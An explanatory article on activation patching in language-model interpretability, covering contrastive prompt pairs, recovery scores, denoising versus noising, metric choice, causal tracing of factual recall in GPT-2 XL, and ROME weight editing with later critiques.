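# Activation patching and contrastive input pairs: locating the information a language model uses

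## How an activation patching experiment works

Activation patching is a technique for studying the inside of a neural network. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the numbers it computed on the first input into its run on the second, and measures how the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, and is mostly used on language models. Causal tracing, interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and resample ablation are other names for activation patching or close variants of it. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda laments the number of names in the reading list *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*.

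Patching is mainly a way to locate the information a model uses. A model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" must hold, somewhere between input and output, information that distinguishes Jordan from a baseball player. Patching can show at which layers, and at which words of the prompt, the model holds that information in a form that affects its answer.

### The parts of a transformer

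Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then updates these vectors in turn, keeping one vector at each token position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers like because it is small, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. Every number or vector the network computes along the way is an activation.

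Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small), each of which copies information from some token positions to another. The second, the MLP layer, transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others; its hidden units are called neurons. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an update and adds it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write the work of layer *l* as two additions, given here without the rescaling step that comes before each part:

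Z′ₗ = Zₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ(Zₗ₋₁)

Zₗ = Z′ₗ + MLPₗ(Z′ₗ)

Z stands for the vectors at all positions. When the equations are applied across all layers, the final vector at each position is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the heads and MLP layers added there. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

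The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* describes the residual stream as a set of lanes, one for each token position. Only attention heads move information between lanes, and in models that generate text from left to right, they move it only from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer receives only the vectors in the lanes after the previous layer, so a researcher who overwrites one of these vectors controls all the information that later layers can get from that position.

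### Why the experiment needs two prompts

Ablation, which deletes an activation by replacing it with zero or with its average over many texts, can show that part of a model matters for the answer "basketball", but not whether that part holds the fact about Jordan. Nanda's reading list illustrates the problem with the Jordan prompt. The model runs many computations at once on those few words. Some detect that the text is in English, others that it is about sport, others that a noun should come next, and one concerns Jordan in particular. If the answer disappears after an ablation, the researcher may have removed the fact about Jordan, or may have removed the information that the text is about sport.

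A contrastive pair isolates the property under study by using two prompts that are otherwise as alike as possible, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Babe Ruth plays the sport of" (Ruth played baseball). Both prompts are in English, are about sport, and call for a noun. The model computes roughly the same things about these shared properties in both runs, so copying that information from one run to the other changes little. The prompts differ in the athlete and therefore in the sport.

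*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the field's main practical guide to the method, shows how the choice of second prompt determines what information the experiment locates. The first prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with the same sentence in Italian locates where the model represents the language of the text. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the landmark and the recall of its city. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates what determines which attribute of the landmark the model recalls. Ablation offers no such choice, because setting an activation to zero disturbs every property it carries. It also tends to push the network into states that no ordinary text produces, so the researcher may be studying a malfunctioning model. Copied activations have the advantage that the model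 produced them on a real sentence.

The two prompts also need the same number of tokens, because patching replaces a vector from one run with the vector at the same position in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models cope with corrupted text, excluded every example whose clean and corrupted versions differed in length, and ran no patching on corruptions that dropped or inserted words.

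### The procedure and the recovery score

Each pair has a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, which does not. The experiment below uses the Jordan prompt as the clean prompt.

1. Choose the two answers to compare: " basketball" for the clean prompt and " baseball" for the corrupted one.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logits of both answers.
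4. Run the corrupted prompt again. At one chosen place, say the residual stream after layer 10 at the last token of the name, overwrite the activation with the saved one. Let the later layers compute as usual.
5. Record the logits of both answers in this patched run.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other place of interest.

The measure in common use is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the contrasting one. On its own a logit difference is hard to interpret, since the gap between two prompts varies from pair to pair. Researchers therefore express the patched value as a share of that gap:

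recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference between " basketball" and " baseball" is +4 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted prompt, which is about Babe Ruth. Patching one vector into the corrupted run raises the difference to +2.6, so the recovery score is (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 5.6 / 7 = 0.8. Replacing one of the hundreds of vectors that the model computed on the corrupted prompt has closed four fifths of the gap, and the model now favours " basketball" over " baseball".

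A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The score falls below 0 if the patch pushes the output the wrong way and rises above 1 if it overshoots. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) sets out the same normalisation, and papers from 2026 still use it. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* applies it at every layer and token position to study how models count characters.

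Step 6 takes the most compute because each patch needs its own run of the model. In *Activation Patching the Residual Stream*, Rogers patched each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B at each of the 28 token positions of a single prompt, which took 2,240 runs.

The procedure came to language models in 2020 from causal mediation analysis, a method used in medical and social statistics. In the textbook example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the components of a language model as mediators. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a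 he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure the indirect effect of one component, they left "nurse" in the text and patched that component alone, setting it to the value it takes when the text says "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the text and held the component at its old value. Researchers can make both measurements because they can rerun a network on the same sentence as often as they like, whereas a patient in a clinical trial has either taken the drug or not.

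In sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. This result gave later researchers a reason to expect that searching for specific locations would be useful. If the effect had been spread evenly over the heads, patching them one at a time would have shown very little.

### Reading a grid of layers and positions

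Researchers usually patch the residual stream first and plot the results as a grid, with layers along one side and tokens along the other. The grid below shows invented recovery scores for the Jordan and Ruth pair in an imaginary 12-layer model. The two tokens of the name share one column because the researcher patched them together.

| Patch made | Name (2 tokens) | " plays" | " the sport" | " of" (last token) |
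|---|---|---|---|---|
| before layer 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after layer 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after layer 6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| after layer 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| after layer 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| after layer 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The top and bottom rows of the grid had to come out as they did. Before the first layer, the vectors at the name's positions hold only the name, so patching them has the same effect as replacing "Babe Ruth" with "Michael Jordan" in the prompt. After the last layer, the model computes its answer from the vector at the last position alone, so copying that vector copies the answer. High scores in these two corners therefore show only that the code works.

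Between the corners, the scores depend on the model. In the drawing, the name's position carries the decisive information through the first half of the network. After layer 8, a patch there recovers only 0.3, because attention heads have already copied most of that information to the last token. The column for " plays" is zero at every layer, so the information does not travel through that word's position. As the tutorial points out, information in a plot laid out like this one can move only right, because heads draw on earlier tokens, and down, because each layer adds to the output of the layers before it.

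Real grids often have this shape. Nanda gives an example for GPT-2 small in *Attribution Patching*. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to a store together, and the text ends with "John gave the bag to", so the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes the answer "John". The high scores are at the changed name until layers 7 and 8, then shift to the last token. Nanda regards the two ends of the grid as unsurprising, but the experiment also showed that the shift is fairly abrupt and does not pass through any token in between.

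In other prompts, the information passes through an intermediate token before it reaches the last one. The tutorial's example is "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", which GPT-2 small can continue with "Hart". When the two prompts differ in the first mention of the first name ("Sarah Hart" for "Alex Hart"), the effect of patching starts at that name, moves to the adjacent surname token at around layer 4, and reaches the last token at around layers 5 and 6. From layer 7 onward, patching any token before the last changes nothing. A single sweep shows that the model stores information about the first name at the surname token, which a reader would not have guessed from the prompt.

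In the far larger Llama model, Rogers asked which of three people shares a profession with Albert Einstein, and replaced Einstein with Taylor Swift in the corrupted prompt. The early layers mattered at "Einstein" and the middle layers at the tokens for Isaac Newton, the correct answer. By layer 34 of 80, the strongest effect was at the last token, where the model needs the information to produce its answer. But this is only one prompt pair, and the results from a single pair can depend on its particular words. Nanda notes that GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit whatever the sentence, a third of the total logit difference of 3. Running each pair in both directions and averaging the results cancels that bias, and using many pairs reduces the effect of other quirks in the wording.

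### Denoising and noising

In the procedure described so far, called denoising, researchers copy clean activations into the corrupted run and look for those that restore the behaviour. In noising, they copy corrupted activations into the clean run and look for those that break the behaviour. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it, and neither result implies the other.

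Their example is a circuit of three components in which A and B feed into C, and C feeds into the output. In the AND version, C works only if both A and B supply the right signal, while in the OR version the right signal from either is enough.

| | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A **and** B | No effect, since B is still corrupted | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs A **or** B | Behaviour returns | No effect, since B is still clean |

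The same holds for B, and patching C has an effect in all four cases. So a researcher who only denoises an AND circuit, or only noises an OR circuit, finds C and wrongly concludes that A and B are irrelevant. Both structures occur in real models. An AND circuit arises when one component processes another's output, and an OR circuit arises when several heads do the same job or a backup head takes over from a damaged one.

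A toy circuit from the same guide illustrates the asymmetry. In this example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors of both words, because corrupting any one of them makes the model lose the answer. Denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean value already includes the effect of everything upstream, so restoring it is enough to recover the answer, while restoring the head without "Peace" has no effect. Denoising therefore finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of places through which the whole signal passes, and can miss essential components that come earlier.

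*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model compares numbers, reports an example of the AND case. Writing a single head's clean output into a corrupted residual stream had almost no effect. To see any difference between heads, the experimenters had to restore the residual stream from the layer below at the same time, and to report the effect of that restoration alone as a baseline.

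Some prompt pairs blur the distinction between denoising and noising. In the Jordan and Ruth pair, each prompt has a proper answer, so the researcher chooses which one counts as clean, and swapping the labels turns denoising into noising. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) handles this by running both directions on 160 prompt pairs in Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, and treating the disruption of one answer as the recovery of the other. It makes no claim about what is necessary or sufficient for a single circuit, because the model may not represent the short-term and long-term options symmetrically. In a strict version of either test, the corrupted prompt should not elicit the behaviour at all, as with the random words in the Nobel example.

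### What a corrupted prompt traces

Patching can only locate information that differs between the two prompts. The John and Mary experiment can't show how GPT-2 small represents that the next word should be a name, because a name should come next in both prompts.

The tutorial's sentence about Alex Hart shows how the same limit can be useful. Producing "Hart" requires three pieces of information, each with its own corrupted prompt: the surname, the first name next to it, and the first name at the end of the prompt.

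| Corrupted prompt | What the patches follow |
|---|---|
| Her name was Alex **Carroll**. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex | The surname, which goes from its own token to the last one, mostly around layer 10 |
| Her name was **Sarah** Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex | The link between first name and surname, which passes through the surname's token |
| Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time **Sarah** | The name to match, which is at the last token from the start |

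The outputs also differ. Patching in "Carroll" makes the model answer "Carroll", but patching in "Sarah" leaves it unable to work out a surname, so it favours neither and the logit difference drops to around zero without changing sign. Anyone who ran only the first experiment would have missed the step in which the model links the two names.

Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices change a result. On sentences of the John and Mary type, GPT-2 small has three attention heads known to copy the answer's name to the output. When the corrupted prompt changed the second mention of the repeated name, patching detected one of the three. When it changed the names in the first half of the sentence, nearly every variant of the method they tried detected all three. Both results are valid, because the first experiment traced which name the sentence repeats, while the second traced the names themselves,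 which are what the copying heads handle. The study recommends replacing tokens with similar tokens rather than adding random noise to the input vectors, the main alternative, because a real sentence keeps the model within the range of inputs it was trained on.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise using a narrow contrast between prompts for a first search, because it helps identify what each component tracks. But checking a finished account of a circuit calls for a wide range of corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit should respond to. The experimenter patches noise into every component outside the circuit and tests whether the behaviour persists.

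### Choosing what to measure

A researcher could record the probability of the right answer, or whether the model gets it right, instead of the logit difference. These measures are easier to explain to an outsider, but they can badly distort the search for the information the model uses.

Probability is exponential in the logits, so the same change in logits can change the probability by very different amounts. In a model with only two possible answers, a component that always adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the right answer from 0.7% to 4.7% if the difference was −5, from 27% to 73% if it was −1, and from 99.3% to 99.9% if it was +5. Logits suit a transformer better because the final vector is a sum and a logit difference is, apart from the rescaling step, a linear function of that vector. Each component's direct contribution is therefore an amount added to the logit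 difference, largely independent of what the other components have done.

Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found this in GPT-2 small, where two heads are known to lower the score of the correct name. The correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and one of the two heads could not be distinguished from the ordinary variation between heads. Both heads were detectable with the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

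Accuracy is a cruder measure because it changes only when the right answer overtakes the wrong one. If five components each contribute a fifth of what the model needs, patching any one of them leaves accuracy at zero, so all five look irrelevant. If four are already working, patching the fifth makes the answer correct, so the fifth looks solely responsible. Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures for one experiment on GPT-2 medium, using a prompt about which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The rank of the right answer jumps at around layer 15 and is flat elsewhere. Probability rises sharply at around layer 17 and then saturates, while the logit difference rises only modestly at that layer. Someone who saw only the probability curve would conclude that one layer was decisive, although the underlying change was gradual.

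Another advantage of the logit difference is that it is unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally. A head that boosts every sport equally would increase the probability of "basketball" without changing the difference between the logits of "basketball" and "baseball". Rogers tracked only the logit of the right answer, which also rises when a patch makes names in general more likely.

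The logit difference has one serious flaw. It can grow because the right answer gained or because the wrong one lost, and in the corrupted run the wrong answer starts far ahead. In the invented example, the difference was +4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. If a patch damages the model so badly that every token gets the same logit, the difference becomes 0 and the recovery score is (0 + 3) / 7, or 0.43, so a broken model appears to have recovered nearly half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logits of the two answers separately. If the patch delivered information about Jordan, the logit for "basketball" should have risen. If it only did damage, the logit for "baseball" will have fallen and the one for "basketball" will have gained little. The probability of the right answer has other faults, but it avoids this one. Calculating a measure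 takes very little compute compared with the runs themselves, so it is sensible to calculate several and look closely wherever they disagree.

### What a location establishes

If a sound experiment patches the residual stream at one layer and position and gives a recovery of 0.9, the vector there carries the difference between the two prompts. The later layers also use that difference, since the output changed when the vector did. Probing, an older technique in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read some property off a network's activations, can't show this, because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, plays no part in the output.

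The result does not show which component computed the information. A residual-stream vector is the sum of everything that earlier layers put there, so a high score at layer 24 may reflect computation done at layer 5. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested this in a study of prompt injection, the hiding of hostile instructions in text that a model processes. Patching the whole residual stream had its largest effect, 90.5%, at layer 24. Patching only what that layer's attention added, or only what its MLP added, accounted for no more than 24% of that effect, so most of the signal came from earlier layers. Patching single heads and MLP layers instead of the residual stream narrows the search, but the uncertainty remains because, as Sun and colleagues point out, a component that looks critical may merely collect or amplify what others have computed.

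Knowing where the information is also doesn't explain how the model computes with it. Nanda's grid for John and Mary follows the information about which name comes second, but at least two procedures could produce the same grid. The model might detect at the second name that it is a repeat and send that conclusion to the last token. Or it might send the name itself and exclude repeated names at the last token. In both cases, the scores would shift from one column to the other at the same layers. The results also apply only to prompts of that type, and the same heads may do unrelated work on other text.

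A researcher who starts with a hypothesis about how a network computes its output can use patching to test it. Interchange interventions, the second line of work from which the method descends, had this purpose. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and the hypothesis is that it first adds x and y and stores the sum at a certain location. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network must output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct sum for either input. If the location stores something else, there is no reason to expect 12. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, the researcher has learned what the location stores as well as that it affects the output.

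*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) reports a less complete match in a real model. The model was BERT, an early transformer from Google, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each pair of sentences differed in a single word, such as "plants" and "flowers". The hypothesised algorithm determines which of the two words is more general, and reverses the verdict if the sentence contains "not". The researchers considered 36 locations where BERT might store the relation between the words, picked the most promising one after random trials, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. They found four groups, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, in which the algorithm correctly predicted the result of every swap between members of the same group. Random effects would almost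 never produce a group larger than 20. But the dataset contained 2,678 examples, and the study did not establish whether BERT handles the others by the same algorithm at a different location.

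## Factual recall: where a model looks up a fact

GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the fact must come from the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching that they named causal tracing to find where the model retrieves such facts. They then changed individual facts by rewriting the weights there. Later experiments support much of their account of recall but show that causal tracing is a poor way to choose which layer to edit.

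### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Causal tracing is denoising with an unusual corrupted run. Meng and colleagues used the same sentence for both runs, rather than a second sentence about another landmark, and corrupted one by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle") before the first layer. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token vectors, which was enough to obscure the subject while leaving the input vectors for "is in downtown" unchanged. They then restored one clean vector at a time and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered.

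They ran this on 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the noised runs, a gap of about 18.6 percentage points. Two sites stood out in the grid of 48 layers and all token positions. The late layers at the last token of the prompt stood out, as in any such grid, but the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name were a new finding. Restoring the single vector after layer 15 at the subject's last token regained 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the gap. When they picked the best layer for each statement, the probability rose to 19.5%, a gain of 11 points, so the most effective layer varies from fact to fact.

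The last token of a name is a natural place for a lookup because it is the first position where the model can use the whole name, but the decisive vector is sometimes at an earlier token. For the maker of Windows Media Player, it was at "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was at "Mitsubishi".

Meng and colleagues also patched the outputs of the MLP layers and of attention separately. Restoring the output of one MLP layer had almost no effect, so they restored windows of ten consecutive layers. At the subject's last token, the best window of MLP outputs regained 6.6 points, while attention outputs regained only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, and its effect peaked around layer 32.

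Another experiment tested whether the MLP layers process information about the subject or only pass it on. The researchers restored a clean vector at the subject's last token but held all the MLP outputs at that token at their noised values. Restoring the vector at the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring it at higher layers helped almost as much as before. An early vector is therefore useful only because the middle MLP layers later process it, and by the higher layers that processing is finished. Holding the attention outputs at their noised values instead did not produce this pattern.

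From these results they proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add properties of that subject to the vector, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the last token. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, open models with 6 and 20 billion parameters, gave similar traces, although attention in the first layers played a larger part.

### How much depends on the method

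Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL and varied one choice at a time, starting with how they corrupted the prompt. They built 145 pairs of prompts with interchangeable subjects from the original dataset, so that a sentence about the Colosseum could serve as the corrupted version of one about the Eiffel Tower. Patching windows of five MLP layers at the subject's last token gave a clear peak around layer 16 when the corruption was noise, but the peak almost disappeared when the subject was swapped. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped subject.

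Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing information, and they found some evidence of this in GPT-2 small. On the John and Mary sentences, the heads that copy the answer normally place 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, the heads behave as usual, with the names' roles exchanged. When it adds noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. But the two corruptions also remove different information. Replacing one European landmark with another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark in Europe, which noise destroys. Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J the swapped prompts gave the sharper peak.

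The choice of measure affects which token looks important. The table gives the total effect of patching MLP layers at the subject's last token, divided by the effect at the subject's middle tokens.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues measured the effect of patching by the change in probability. When the effect is measured by logit difference instead, patching the last token has barely more effect than patching the middle tokens, and if the input is corrupted with noise, the middle tokens have the larger effect.

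Patching MLP layers in windows also raises the peak. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching neighbouring layers together with the sum of their effects when patched one at a time. Patching them together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of three, five and ten layers. Layers patched together may complete a computation that none of them can complete alone, or they may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. A peak at layer 17 in a plot made with ten-layer windows therefore describes the joint effect of ten layers. There is good evidence that MLP layers process the subject in the first half of the network, but only weak evidence for any particular layer.

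### Three steps of recall

Causal tracing finds vectors that contain useful information, but it doesn't track how that information moves between tokens. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this movement in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completes correctly. In one example, "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership, and the attribute to retrieve is Apple. They found that the models retrieve the attribute in three steps.

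**The model adds related information to the subject's vector.** Geva and colleagues took the vector at the subject's last token and converted it into scores for every word in the vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the vector for "Iron Man" gave high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Across many subjects, they measured the share of the 50 top-scoring tokens that also appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero cut it by about 88%, whereas doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. When the subject comes first in the sentence, the model has to prepare many facts at once, because the subject's vector can't depend on the words that follow. For example, nothing at "Beats Music" indicates that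 the question will be about the owner.

The researchers blocked the last token from attending to certain earlier tokens, over windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the tokens outside the subject, such as the relation "is owned by", lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject's tokens at later layers lowered it by up to 60%. The last token therefore receives the relation before it receives information about the subject.

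**Attention extracts the attribute.** For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token scored the model's eventual answer above every other word, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads select from that vector rather than just copying what is most prominent in it. Extraction also depends on the enrichment, since successful extractions fell by up to half when Geva and colleagues supplied attention with the subject's vectors from early layers.

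This account agrees with Meng and colleagues about the subject's last token and the role of MLP layers, but it locates storage in early MLP layers as well as middle ones, and also in attention heads. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, some head's own weights linked the subject to the attribute. Converting intermediate vectors into word scores gives only an approximation, which is poor in early layers. Blocking attention is also imperfect, because information can still move between tokens at layers outside the blocked window. The experiments identify the layers that add facts to the subject, but not how the neurons inside them do so. Other researchers have since tried to work that out neuron by neuron.

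### Rewriting a fact at the traced site

If the middle MLP layers store facts, changing their weights should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). An MLP layer contains two weight matrices. The first determines how strongly each neuron responds, and the second, *W*, turns those responses into the layer's output. ROME treats *W* as a lookup table. The pattern of neuron responses is a key *k* that identifies the subject, and the output *v* = *Wk* is a value that holds the subject's properties. To make the model recall that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME takes three steps.

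1. Record the neuron responses at the last token of "Space Needle" after a range of short random texts, and average them to get the key *k*\*.
2. Search for an output vector *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower.
3. Change *W* so that the new key gives the new value, while disturbing the table's other entries as little as possible.

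The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, as required. For another key *k*, the change in output is proportional to (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small for most unrelated subjects.

On 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects that should not change, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited prompts, but only 40.4% on the similar subjects. The edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle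 is does not change which landmark it names for Seattle.

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different tokens and layers. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token in layer 18, close to the site that tracing had found. They took the match as confirmation that they knew where the model stores facts. But the match was between averages over many facts, so it did not show that tracing one fact reveals where to edit that fact.

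### Testing the link fact by fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues made that comparison on 652 facts that GPT-J knows. For each fact, they traced the effect of the MLP layers, using noise and five-layer windows. They also edited the fact with ROME at each of nine layers between 1 and 28, and scored each edit by how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability it achieved. If tracing indicates where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect there.

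A larger tracing effect did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing had placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the usual editing range of layers 4–9, yet edits at layer 6 achieved an average score of 99%.

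ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little for tracing to predict. Most of the explained variance therefore probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried tasks and editing methods where tracing had more room to help. They erased facts, strengthened them, and pushed the model back to the answer it gives under noise. They also trained it to give the right answer when the subject is noised, which reproduces the conditions of tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and edit success was strongest in the task built to imitate tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. The main result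 also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they scored edits by paraphrases or by their side effects on similar subjects.

The two sets of results are compatible. Averaged over many facts, both tracing and editing have their strongest effects in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the importance of that token. Tracing a particular fact adds almost no information beyond this average pattern.

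### Carrying, producing and overriding

Because the residual stream is a sum, an edit can succeed at a layer that plays no part in storing the fact. Suppose, hypothetically, that attention reads the Space Needle's vector at layer 20, and that the MLP layers from 10 to 15 each add 1 unit in the direction of "Seattle". Tracing will point to layers 10–15. An edit at layer 6 that adds 20 units in the direction of "Paris" will still make the model answer "Paris", because attention reads the total, where 20 outweighs 6. Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, in which many layers could store a given fact and training happens to use some of them. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a fact equally well. The explanation remains a hypothesis, and Hase and colleagues point out a difficulty with it. Later layers depend on receiving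 the right input from earlier ones, so it ought to matter where information enters.

Causal tracing shows which vectors carry a fact during a run, and testing edits layer by layer shows at which layers changing the weights can override it. These findings are easy to confuse with each other and with identifying the weights that produce the fact. Neither method identifies those weights, because a component can have a high patching score whether it produces the fact or only relays it.

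Sun and colleagues developed weight patching to try to find the weights that produce an ability. The method needs two models with the same architecture, only one of which has the ability. The researchers run the weaker model on a fixed input, replace the weights of one attention head or one neuron with those from the stronger model, and measure how much of the difference between the models this removes. They applied the method to instruction following, using pairs of Llama models from before and after instruction tuning. They measured how closely the model's internal state matched a direction associated with obeying the instruction.

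For an instruction to write in capital letters, patching activations from the tuned model into the base model highlighted attention heads in the middle layers, while patching weights highlighted neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them recovered little, as expected if they relay a signal from elsewhere. Disabling the neurons also damaged performance, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues then traced the inputs of the top 20 heads in the 3-billion-parameter model back to a set of neurons. This set overlapped with the neurons found by weight patching by 35% on average across six tasks. The two methods therefore seem to find different stages of one process, though the match is partial. Weight patching can find only what differs between the two models, and this study did not test factual recall.

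In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-2 XL, on invented information about which actors star together in which films. They then ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights while it processed chosen tokens. Switching at the first actor's name and at the last token of the prompt restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while switching at all the other tokens instead restored almost none.

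In some cases one of the two places was enough. The name alone sufficed when the model had added the new fact to the actor's vector, as in the account by Geva and colleagues. The last token alone could also suffice, even though the original weights, which had not been trained on the fact, had processed the name. Nief and colleagues traced this second route to attention and to the MLP layers just before the output, where the model retrieves the fact as it answers. A model with both routes resembles an OR circuit, so disabling only one of them may have little effect. Facts learned in brief fine-tuning may not be stored like those from the original training, although the results also held for Wikipedia articles about films that came out after one of the models was released.

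### Tracing in newer models

Recent studies have again found strong effects at the subject's last token, including in models released after 2022. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced knowledge of rules and reports the strongest effects at that token in GPT-J, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

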